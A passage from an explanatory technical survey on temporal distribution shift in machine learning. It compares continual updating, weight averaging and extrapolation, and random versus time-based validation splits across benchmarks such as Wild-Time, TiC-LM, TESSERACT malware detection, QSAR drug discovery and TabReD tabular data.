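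About 44% of the training titles for this task date from 2007 to 2010, and ordinary training gives them the same weight as titles from 2016. A model that trains on 2016 last has most recently seen the newest vocabulary, along with category proportions closer to those of the test years. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad found these proportions to be important on the arXiv data. The 2016 training set alone has more than 120,000 titles, so the model still has enough examples when it specialises in recent years.

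FMoW-Time differs in each respect. Adding future images to the training data raised accuracy by only 3.7 points, so the model loses little by being out of date. Most of the training images are from the last three years anyway. Specialising also does more harm, because 62 categories share about 77,000 training images, and few of those are from the early years. Under Eval-Stream, 500 training steps on the 1,338 images from 2007 are about 24 passes through them, enough for the model to start memorising individual images.

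This explains why favouring recent images doesn't help, but probably not the whole ten-point loss. Fine-tuning was also ten points worse on held-out images from the training years. Eight of the 13 methods have past accuracies between 46.6% and 47.7% on this task, including SimCLR and SwaV, which have no particular connection to training order. These two spent half of their steps learning without labels. Too little effective training seems to be at least part of the reason for the low accuracy of all eight.

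### Does past accuracy pick the right method?

The same experiments show how well a developer could have used past scores to choose between training methods. The table compares the method with the best past score to the one with the best future score.

| Task | Best on past data | Best on future data | Future points lost by choosing on past score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | SWA | SWA | 0 |
| FMoW-Time | ordinary training | ordinary training | 0 |
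| HuffPost | SWA | mixup | 0.2 |
| arXiv | ordinary training | EWC | 4.5 |
| Readmission | EWC | EWC | 0 |
| Mortality | ordinary training | CORAL-T | 5.1 |

On FMoW-Time, a line fitted to the past and future accuracy of all 13 methods, in plain percentages, has an R² of 0.985, and the top five methods rank in the same order on past and future images. On arXiv, R² is 0.33 for the 11 methods, and nearly zero without IRM-T, which has low accuracy on both past and future titles. The two methods with the best past accuracy, ordinary training and CORAL-T, rank sixth and ninth on future titles. These R² values are new calculations from the published averages.

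As with other sets of models, past and future accuracy fall close to a line on satellite images but not on arXiv. The results also suggest one reason why arXiv differs. Wild-Time averages past accuracy over all the training years, so a model that has specialised in the last few gets a low score because it does poorly on older data, such as 2007's, even though this doesn't matter to a developer who cares about 2017.

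### Updating with new data

Yao and colleagues present their Eval-Stream results as plots, without a table. The results are similar overall, with no method consistently ahead. The invariant methods do slightly better than the continual ones on most tasks, but not on FMoW-Time, HuffPost or arXiv. Yao and colleagues give two reasons for the weak results of continual learning: most such methods aim to prevent forgetting, and those that also aim to help with future tasks had shown gains only on artificial sequences of tasks.

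Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, provide the missing numbers for four of the datasets, along with a more ambitious test. They update a model period by period and save its weights θ each time, then ask whether the saved weights can be combined into a model that does better on future data than the latest one. They try three ways:

- averaging the weights from past periods
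- shrinking the latest weights, by multiplying them all by a number α between 0 and 1
- extrapolating, by adding α × (θ_t − θ_{t−1}) to the latest weights θ_t, so that they continue in the direction of the last change.

The rationale for shrinking is that weights tend to grow during training, and large weights make a model too confident in patterns from the latest period. Madaan and colleagues choose α using only past data. They pick the value that would have worked best for the current period if they had chosen it one period earlier.

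The table gives average accuracy on the next 10 years for Yearbook, 6 for arXiv and FMoW, and 3 for HuffPost.

| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Latest model, shrunk | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary training on all data so far | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
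| EWC | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |

No method clearly beats the latest model. EWC on Yearbook and ordinary training on FMoW are slightly ahead, but their leads are smaller than the variation between runs. The shrunk model scores the same as the latest model because the best α on these datasets was 1, which leaves the weights unchanged. Extrapolation is worst on every dataset, although its FMoW score is unreliable because the paper reports a worst-case accuracy higher than the average.

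The latest model beats ordinary training by 4.5 points on arXiv, almost the same margin as under Eval-Fix. On FMoW it trails ordinary training by only half a point, compared with ten under Eval-Fix. This is further evidence that the ten-point gap came mostly from the details of training, not from favouring recent images.

Madaan and colleagues also updated T5, a pretrained language model, every month on news from 2012 to 2016 and tested each version on the following 12 months. Averaging and extrapolation again made predictions worse. Shrinking the weights by about 4% helped the small T5 model slightly. In a yearly version of the experiment, perplexity on text from two years ahead fell from 7.66 to 7.59.

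### Why extrapolation fails

If a model's weights changed steadily as the world changed, the next update could be predicted from the last one. Madaan and colleagues tested this on news summaries, using future data to choose α. Even then, the best value varied erratically from month to month and was often negative, which means the model would have done better with its weights moved back towards their earlier values.

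One difficulty is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. The difference between two sets of weights therefore combines real changes in the function with arbitrary rearrangement.

In a simulation, the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the true weights follow a smooth cubic curve over time. A linear model has only one best set of weights for each period, so its fitted weights follow the curve and extrapolating them works well. A neural network fits each period of the same data just as well, but its extrapolated weights drift away from the right size, which makes its predictions less accurate.

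Sequential training reduces the problem. Each month's model starts from the previous month's weights and usually stays close to them, so the weights change smoothly instead of jumping between unrelated solutions. Averaging and extrapolation both worked better with models trained in sequence than with models that each restarted from the same pretrained weights. The latest model itself also improved, presumably because it kept useful knowledge from earlier months. The next change in the weights still isn't predictable, since the models have only been trained on news up to this month and next month's news may be about something else.

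### Time vectors need data from the future

*Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* had reported more success with arithmetic on weights. A time vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on one period and its original pretrained weights. To move a classifier from year j to year k, the method combines three of them:

new vector = α₁ × (task vector for year j) + α₂ × (text vector for year k) − α₃ × (text vector for year j).

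The task vector comes from labelled examples, such as tweets marked with the author's party. The text vectors come from unlabelled text, so their difference should capture how language changed between years j and k. The method improved party classification and news summaries with the larger T5 models, and the gains tended to be larger when the two years were further apart. The smallest model did not improve on party classification.

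The method needs text from year k, so it cannot prepare a model for a year that hasn't happened yet. This matters less to a team already working in year k, because text usually arrives long before labels. The bigger problem is that the researchers tried every combination of α₁, α₂ and α₃ on a grid and reported the best result on the target year, which requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without. Rescaling the old task vector, with no new text, also helped on many tasks when they chose the scale in the same way. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from choosing the best setting after seeing the results.

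Averaging all the yearly models worked less well than training one model on all the years. For party classification, the plain average had an F1 of 0.61, the best single-year model 0.71, and the model trained on all the years 0.79.

### Newer methods that report gains

Two later methods have reported gains on Wild-Time without using future data, and both avoid the problem of unrelated solutions. In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) first train one model on all the past data. They then fine-tune it on each period in turn, from newest to oldest, using SI to keep the weights close together. From the main directions in which the weights vary, they forecast which versions should be closest to the future, and they make those versions count most in the final average.

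With the new method, accuracy on future data rose from 88.5% to 96.0% on Yearbook, from 59.8% to 62.5% on FMoW and from 71.5% to 72.1% on HuffPost. DiWA, which averages models without using their dates, reached 95.4% on Yearbook, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on the forecast. On FMoW, DiWA reached 60.8%, so the new method's use of time may add more there. Ordinary training also scored nine points higher on Yearbook than in the original benchmark, so the change in set-up raised accuracy more than the new method did.

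Averaging worked for Liu and colleagues but failed for Madaan and colleagues, probably because they averaged very different kinds of models. Liu and colleagues averaged slight variations on a model that had already seen all the data, whereas Madaan and colleagues averaged successive models that had each finished training on a single period.

The second method, LoTiC, does extrapolate. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) write the change to each weight matrix at time t as B × F(t) × A. The matrices A and B are the same for all periods, and only the small matrix F(t) changes. All periods therefore share a set of coordinates, which makes differences between them easier to compare. In the standard version, F(t) is exp(tW), which changes smoothly over time and depends on one learned matrix, W.

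LoTiC ranked first in nine of ten settings on real data, including Yearbook, HuffPost and arXiv, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the failure of simple extrapolation doesn't rule out every kind of extrapolation. But LoTiC still assumes that past change will continue along a learned curve, and no method that relies on this assumption could have anticipated the words that COVID-19 brought into German newspaper comments in March 2020.

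### Ten years of web data

The same question applies to large language models, which are much more expensive to update. In continual pretraining, a model is trained further on a stream of new text instead of being retrained from scratch. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes this as a shift from learning a sequence of labelled tasks to learning from an evolving body of text.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test, *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the earliest month, then on each later month in order. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the data up to its cutoff. Training all seven took 2.6 times as much computation as training one continually updated model.

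The table shows how much higher each approach's perplexity was, on average, than that of a reference model trained on all the months together, so lower numbers are better.

| Approach | Months before the latest update | Latest month | Months after the latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| EWC | +5.7% | +1.1% | +16.4% |
| Half new and half old data, with a falling learning rate | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
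| Retraining every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

(The percentages are conversions from the logarithms in the paper. The updated models can beat the reference model because they trained on more text in total.)

Continual updating matches or beats periodic retraining here, with much less compute. Mixing old data into the updates, known as replay, nearly eliminates forgetting. The old data might not need to be stored, because *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found, mostly with very small models, that text generated by the model itself can be used instead.

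None of this makes the models much better at predicting text newer than their training data. In the last column, which covers gaps averaging a little over three years, every approach is 16% to 18% worse than the reference model. An updated model is close to the reference on the latest month because it has just trained on text from that month, but its predictions then start to go out of date like any other model's.

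The right amount of old data depends on the subject, as it did for arXiv and FMoW-Time. Li and colleagues compared training on new data only with replay that gives equal weight to every month so far. Replay raised perplexity by about 6% on future documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, since much of the old data predates the library. It lowered perplexity by about 2% for NumPy, a much older library, and by about 3% for answers to mathematics questions.

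The ten updating methods that Li and colleagues tested with the larger training budget rank in exactly the same order on the latest month as on later months. Periodic retraining fits into the same order. The ranking on older months is almost the reverse. These methods are variants of one model, and the scores are perplexities instead of accuracies, so other kinds of model might not show such a clear pattern. But the pattern is the same on arXiv, where the methods that scored best over all the training years were not the best afterwards.

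### A shorter gap to predict across

Updating brings the newest training data closer to the data the model will face, so drift has fewer years to make a past score misleading. In the earlier example of steadily fading differences, using past accuracy to choose between two closely matched models usually identifies the one that will be better a year later, but does little better than chance at 20 years. A team that updates every year only has to predict which model will be better one year ahead.

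Each update also produces a new model, and the old model's score doesn't apply to it. The team has to measure accuracy again on held-out data, and if it is comparing several methods, it has to update all of them first.

Delays in labelling often limit how recent a model's training data can be. Suppose a hospital updates its model every January and takes six months to confirm each outcome. The newest labelled case is then six months old on the day of the update and 18 months old just before the next one. Monthly updates would keep that age between six and seven months, and only faster labelling could bring it below six.

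## Is recent past data a better guide than a random held-out set?

Developers choosing a model have no data from the future, so they have to rely on scores from past data. Besides the test set, they usually hold out a validation set to compare models and settings and to decide when to stop training. Either set can be a random sample or the most recent data, and the best choice for one may not be the best for the other.

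### Three ways to validate

Suppose a developer has labelled data from 2018 to 2022 and will start using the model in January 2023.

| Method | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | train and validate | train and validate | train and validate | train and validate | train and validate |
| Latest period | train | train | train | train | validate |
| Rolling, round 1 | train | train | validate | | |
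| Rolling, round 2 | train | train | train | validate | |
| Rolling, round 3 | train | train | train | train | validate |

Validation on a random held-out set measures accuracy on data from the same period as the training data. Validation on the most recent period measures accuracy on later data, for example how well a model trained on data up to 2021 does in 2022. Rolling validation repeats this test at several cutoffs and averages the scores, so one unusual year matters less. With three cutoffs, however, each candidate model has to be trained three times instead of once.

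Holding out the latest period keeps the model from learning from the 2022 data, which is probably the most similar to the 2023 data. The developer can choose a model first and then retrain it on all five years, but then has no data left to measure the retrained model's accuracy. If the developer normally stops training a neural network when validation accuracy peaks, the second training run also has to reuse the number of epochs from the first.

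### How far random splits overstate later accuracy

Malware and drug discovery researchers have long compared random splits with time splits. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two published malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of which were malware. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores.

| How they divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
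|---|---|---|
| At random, over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware programs fall into families of similar programs, and a random split puts members of nearly every family in the training set. In real use, a detector also has to detect malware from families that appeared after it was trained. But drift may not explain the whole drop in performance, because the training set contains 90% of three years' apps in the random split and only one year's apps in the time split.

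An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the drop. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both the training and test sets, the time-split scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96. A program that labelled every app as malware would score 0.95 on such a test set. They therefore require a realistic share of malware in the test set, and training data older than the test data. They also require malware and harmless apps from the same months, because otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones.

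The random split also hid a difference between detectors. A deep learning detector scored about the same as DREBIN on that split, but averaged 0.64 over the two later years, while DREBIN averaged 0.58. DREBIN was still ahead in the first few months, so the better choice depended on how long the detector would run without retraining.

In drug discovery, chemists use models to predict a compound's effect from its structure. Sheridan (2013) compared three ways of estimating how well such models predict untested compounds, and found that a time split came closest. A random split was too optimistic, and holding out whole classes of compounds was too pessimistic. Sheridan recommended using time splits alongside random ones.

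*SIMPD* (2023), which analyses more than 130 projects at the drug company Novartis, explains why the order of the compounds matters. Later compounds differ in structure from earlier ones and tend to be more potent. This drift occurs partly because chemists design later compounds using what they learned from earlier ones.

Almendra and Falcao (2026), in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, compared random and time splits on 14 public datasets. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. With a random split, the models scored 0.75 in validation and 0.72 on the held-out compounds. With a time split, they scored 0.73 in validation on only older compounds and 0.19 on newer ones.

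Similarity between training and test compounds explains part of the drop. When Almendra and Falcao removed the random test compounds that closely resembled a training compound, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.48, still far above 0.19. None of their four model types consistently avoided the drop. It may be smaller within one company, because successive papers in a public database often come from unrelated projects.

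Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026), in *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*, used 15 datasets from the drug company Merck and kept the most recently tested compounds for the final test. They divided the older compounds into training and test sets in 15 ways. Every split overstated the score on the final test, by a median of 0.02 to 0.22 in rank correlation. The smallest overestimates came from sorting compounds into ten clusters by similarity and holding out whole clusters. A developer whose data has no dates may therefore get a fair estimate by testing on unfamiliar examples, but Sheridan's result for whole classes shows that the examples can be too unfamiliar.

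When a model must reach a certain level of accuracy, even a small overestimate can lead a developer to deploy one that falls short. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, trained models to filter out false alarms in circuit board inspection. A model had to remove at least 40% of the false alarms and miss at most 1% of real defects. On a random test set from the first half of the data, two models met both targets on average over ten runs. They were then tested on five successive periods from the second half. Both exceeded the 1% limit in every period, with one missing 5% to 9% of defects and the other 10% to 15%.

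### Which models do better on later data?

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the choice of split changes how models rank on tabular data (rows and columns). The researchers judged that 53 of 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks might drift over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time split. They built a new benchmark from eight industrial datasets, for tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults, grocery delivery times and the weather.

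They made three time splits and three random splits of each dataset, with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes, and trained each model with 15 random seeds. They compared four models:

- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones
- a plain neural network
- MLP-PLR, a neural network with a learned encoding for numerical inputs
- TabR, which looks up similar rows in the training data when it makes a prediction.

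XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on later data than on random test data for six of the eight datasets. TabR also looked better with random splits, where it beat the plain network on two datasets and XGBoost on a third. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may exploit information that random splits leak from the test period. They suspect that models like TabR do worse on later data because old rows become less useful for predicting new ones.

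XGBoost was still a good choice. In the main comparison of 18 methods on later data, it had the second-best average rank (2.9), behind MLP-PLR networks whose predictions were averaged together (2.4). The plain network had an average rank of 5.0, and TabR 6.0. A developer who picked XGBoost for its results on random splits would usually have done well, but one who picked TabR could have done better with a plain network.

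### Why validating on the newest data can hurt

For their main comparison, Rubachev and colleagues trained on the oldest data, validated on a later period and tested on the latest. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the same test sets but split the earlier data at random into training and validation sets. This change alone improved the scores of 11 methods by 2.17% on average.

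They then tried another time split that trains on the newest data and validates on the oldest. In the example above, the developer would validate on 2018 and train on 2019 to 2022. If the data drifts at a steady rate, the 2018 data differs from the training data about as much as data from the near future does, but in the opposite direction. This split improved scores by 2.18%, almost the same as the random split.

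Cai and Ye attribute the improvement to two causes, which they measured separately on three of the methods:

- **Training lag.** Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the same validation and test sets, improved scores by 1.62%. ModernNCA, which also looks up similar rows, gained most, at 2.19%.
- **Validation bias.** The usual validation set is closer in time to the training data than the test set is, so it favours models that do well over a short gap. Making the two gaps more alike, with the same training and test sets, improved scores by 0.59%.

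Validating on the oldest data lowered scores by 0.91% compared with another split that had an equally short training lag. The gain from newer training data was larger, so the net effect was positive on average.

These averages combine very different results across datasets. Cai and Ye report that TabR improved by an average of 2.20% with the new split. In their detailed scores, it improved by about 11% for Moscow house prices and 7% for predicting whether customers redeem an offer, but got slightly worse on average across the other six datasets. The house-price and offers datasets also have the most uneven sampling over time, so a validation set with a fixed number of rows may cover a much longer or shorter period than intended. Cai and Ye say that their argument for validating on the oldest data is weaker in such cases.

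They prefer their own split to the random one because its scores varied less. The standard deviation of the scores rose by 154% with random validation and by 17% with their split. But the random-validation figure combines three different splits, while the others reflect only changes in random seed, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

In experiments by Pendlebury and colleagues, the malware detector DREBIN scored 0.76 on apps older than its training data and 0.58 on newer ones. A detector can recognise malware families that predate its training data, but that data contains no examples of families that appeared later. A score on the oldest data would therefore be too optimistic, though it could still help in deciding when to stop training.

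### The test set and the validation set

The two tabular studies are compatible because they change different parts of the experiment. Rubachev and colleagues show that testing on data from a later period can change how models compare. Cai and Ye accept this and test every method on later data. They show that the newest data outside the test set is often more useful for training than for validation.

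A random validation set can therefore help produce a good model and still overestimate its accuracy. For example, Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira found that SPXY, a method that spreads the training compounds as widely as possible, overestimated later scores the most, yet the models trained with it were among the best on the later compounds. SPXY gives the model varied training examples and leaves easy ones for the test.

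Random validation may work less well on other kinds of data. On the arXiv titles, for example, past accuracy was a poor guide to when to stop training. A developer can check this with a procedure that uses the newest data for both purposes, one after the other:

1. Set aside the latest period as a test set.
2. Train each candidate on the older data, dividing it into training and validation sets in more than one way.
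3. Compare the results on the latest period and choose a model and a training method.
4. Retrain the chosen model on all the data, including the latest period.

The model scored in step 3 was trained on older data than the final model, so the final model will probably do better over the same future period. If step 3 compares many candidates, the best score will be partly luck, and the developer will need another, later period to estimate accuracy.

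### Matching the test to the way the model will be used

The time gap between the training data and the test cases should match the gap the model will face in use. The hospital in the earlier example uses its model when the newest training case is 6 to 18 months old, so it should test each candidate on cases from 6 to 18 months after the end of its training data. A test on the following month would be too easy and could also favour the wrong model, as results from the first few months favoured DREBIN. An extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), lets researchers set the test window to the period they care about, such as the next three months.

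Choosing the right gap between training and test data can make a large difference to measured accuracy. *Moirae* (2026) reports that CL-Malware, a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, had an accuracy of 92.5% on apps from 2017 and 61.5% on apps from 2021. But accuracy doesn't always fall as the gap grows. In *McNdroid* (2026), detectors trained on apps from 2013 did much worse on later apps, but they didn't always do worse in the later of two test periods than in the earlier one.

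Testing at several cutoffs guards against relying on one unusual year. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, use the term "temporal luck" for a split that happens to favour one detector. They trained five detectors on each year's apps and tested them on the next year's. The table shows results for three of the detectors on one dataset. Each score averages the monthly F1 scores over the test year, with half weight for the first and last months.

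| Detector | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCC | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| RAMDA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| MalScan | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

HCC had the best score, or tied for it, in all four years, so a developer who chose it on its results up to 2017 would have been right about 2018. But RAMDA scored higher than MalScan three years in a row and then scored 0.28 lower in 2018. Rolling validation would have ranked these two wrongly, and there was no sign of the reversal in the earlier scores. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting both the average over cutoffs and the standard deviation, but RAMDA's scores had varied little up to 2017, so a developer could not have foreseen the reversal from its standard deviation either.

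On the other dataset, DREBIN beat MalScan by 0.10 to 0.33 in each of the first three years. MalScan won by 0.03 in the fourth, so choosing DREBIN would have meant only a slightly lower score that year.

### When recent data misleads

The latest period is a poor guide if it is unusual or if something changes right after it, as when the pandemic changed the German newspaper comments. Regular cycles cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, so a validation period needs to cover the same hours, weekdays and seasons as the period in which the model will be used. For example, Rubachev and colleagues found that errors in predicting restaurant cooking times rose sharply at certain times of day.

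The newest labels may also be unreliable. Antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to stabilize, which is one reason Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016. A recent period may also contain too few examples. One of the two datasets that Chow and colleagues studied has only 75 apps from December 2016, few enough to distort the scores for that month.

Even the dates can be wrong, because many malware studies date an app by a timestamp in its code, which attackers can change. Old malware also comes back, so a detector in 2019 may face an app from 2014. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date when the app appeared in the store, because it shows what users could download at the time.

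A time split also can't show how well a model will work on data from a new source. In another experiment, which did not split the apps by time, Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on Google Play apps. It scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from other stores. Anyone planning to use a model in a new store, hospital or country needs test data from that place, even if the data is a few years old.

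If the data hardly drifts, a random split is the better choice, since it covers every period and leaves recent data for training. *SIMPD* gives the example of routine laboratory tests that a drug company runs on compounds from all its projects, where the results have no strong trend over time. A developer can look for drift by holding out the latest period and comparing accuracy on it with accuracy on held-out data from earlier periods. If each candidate model scores about the same on both and the models' ranking doesn't change, random validation has probably been safe so far.
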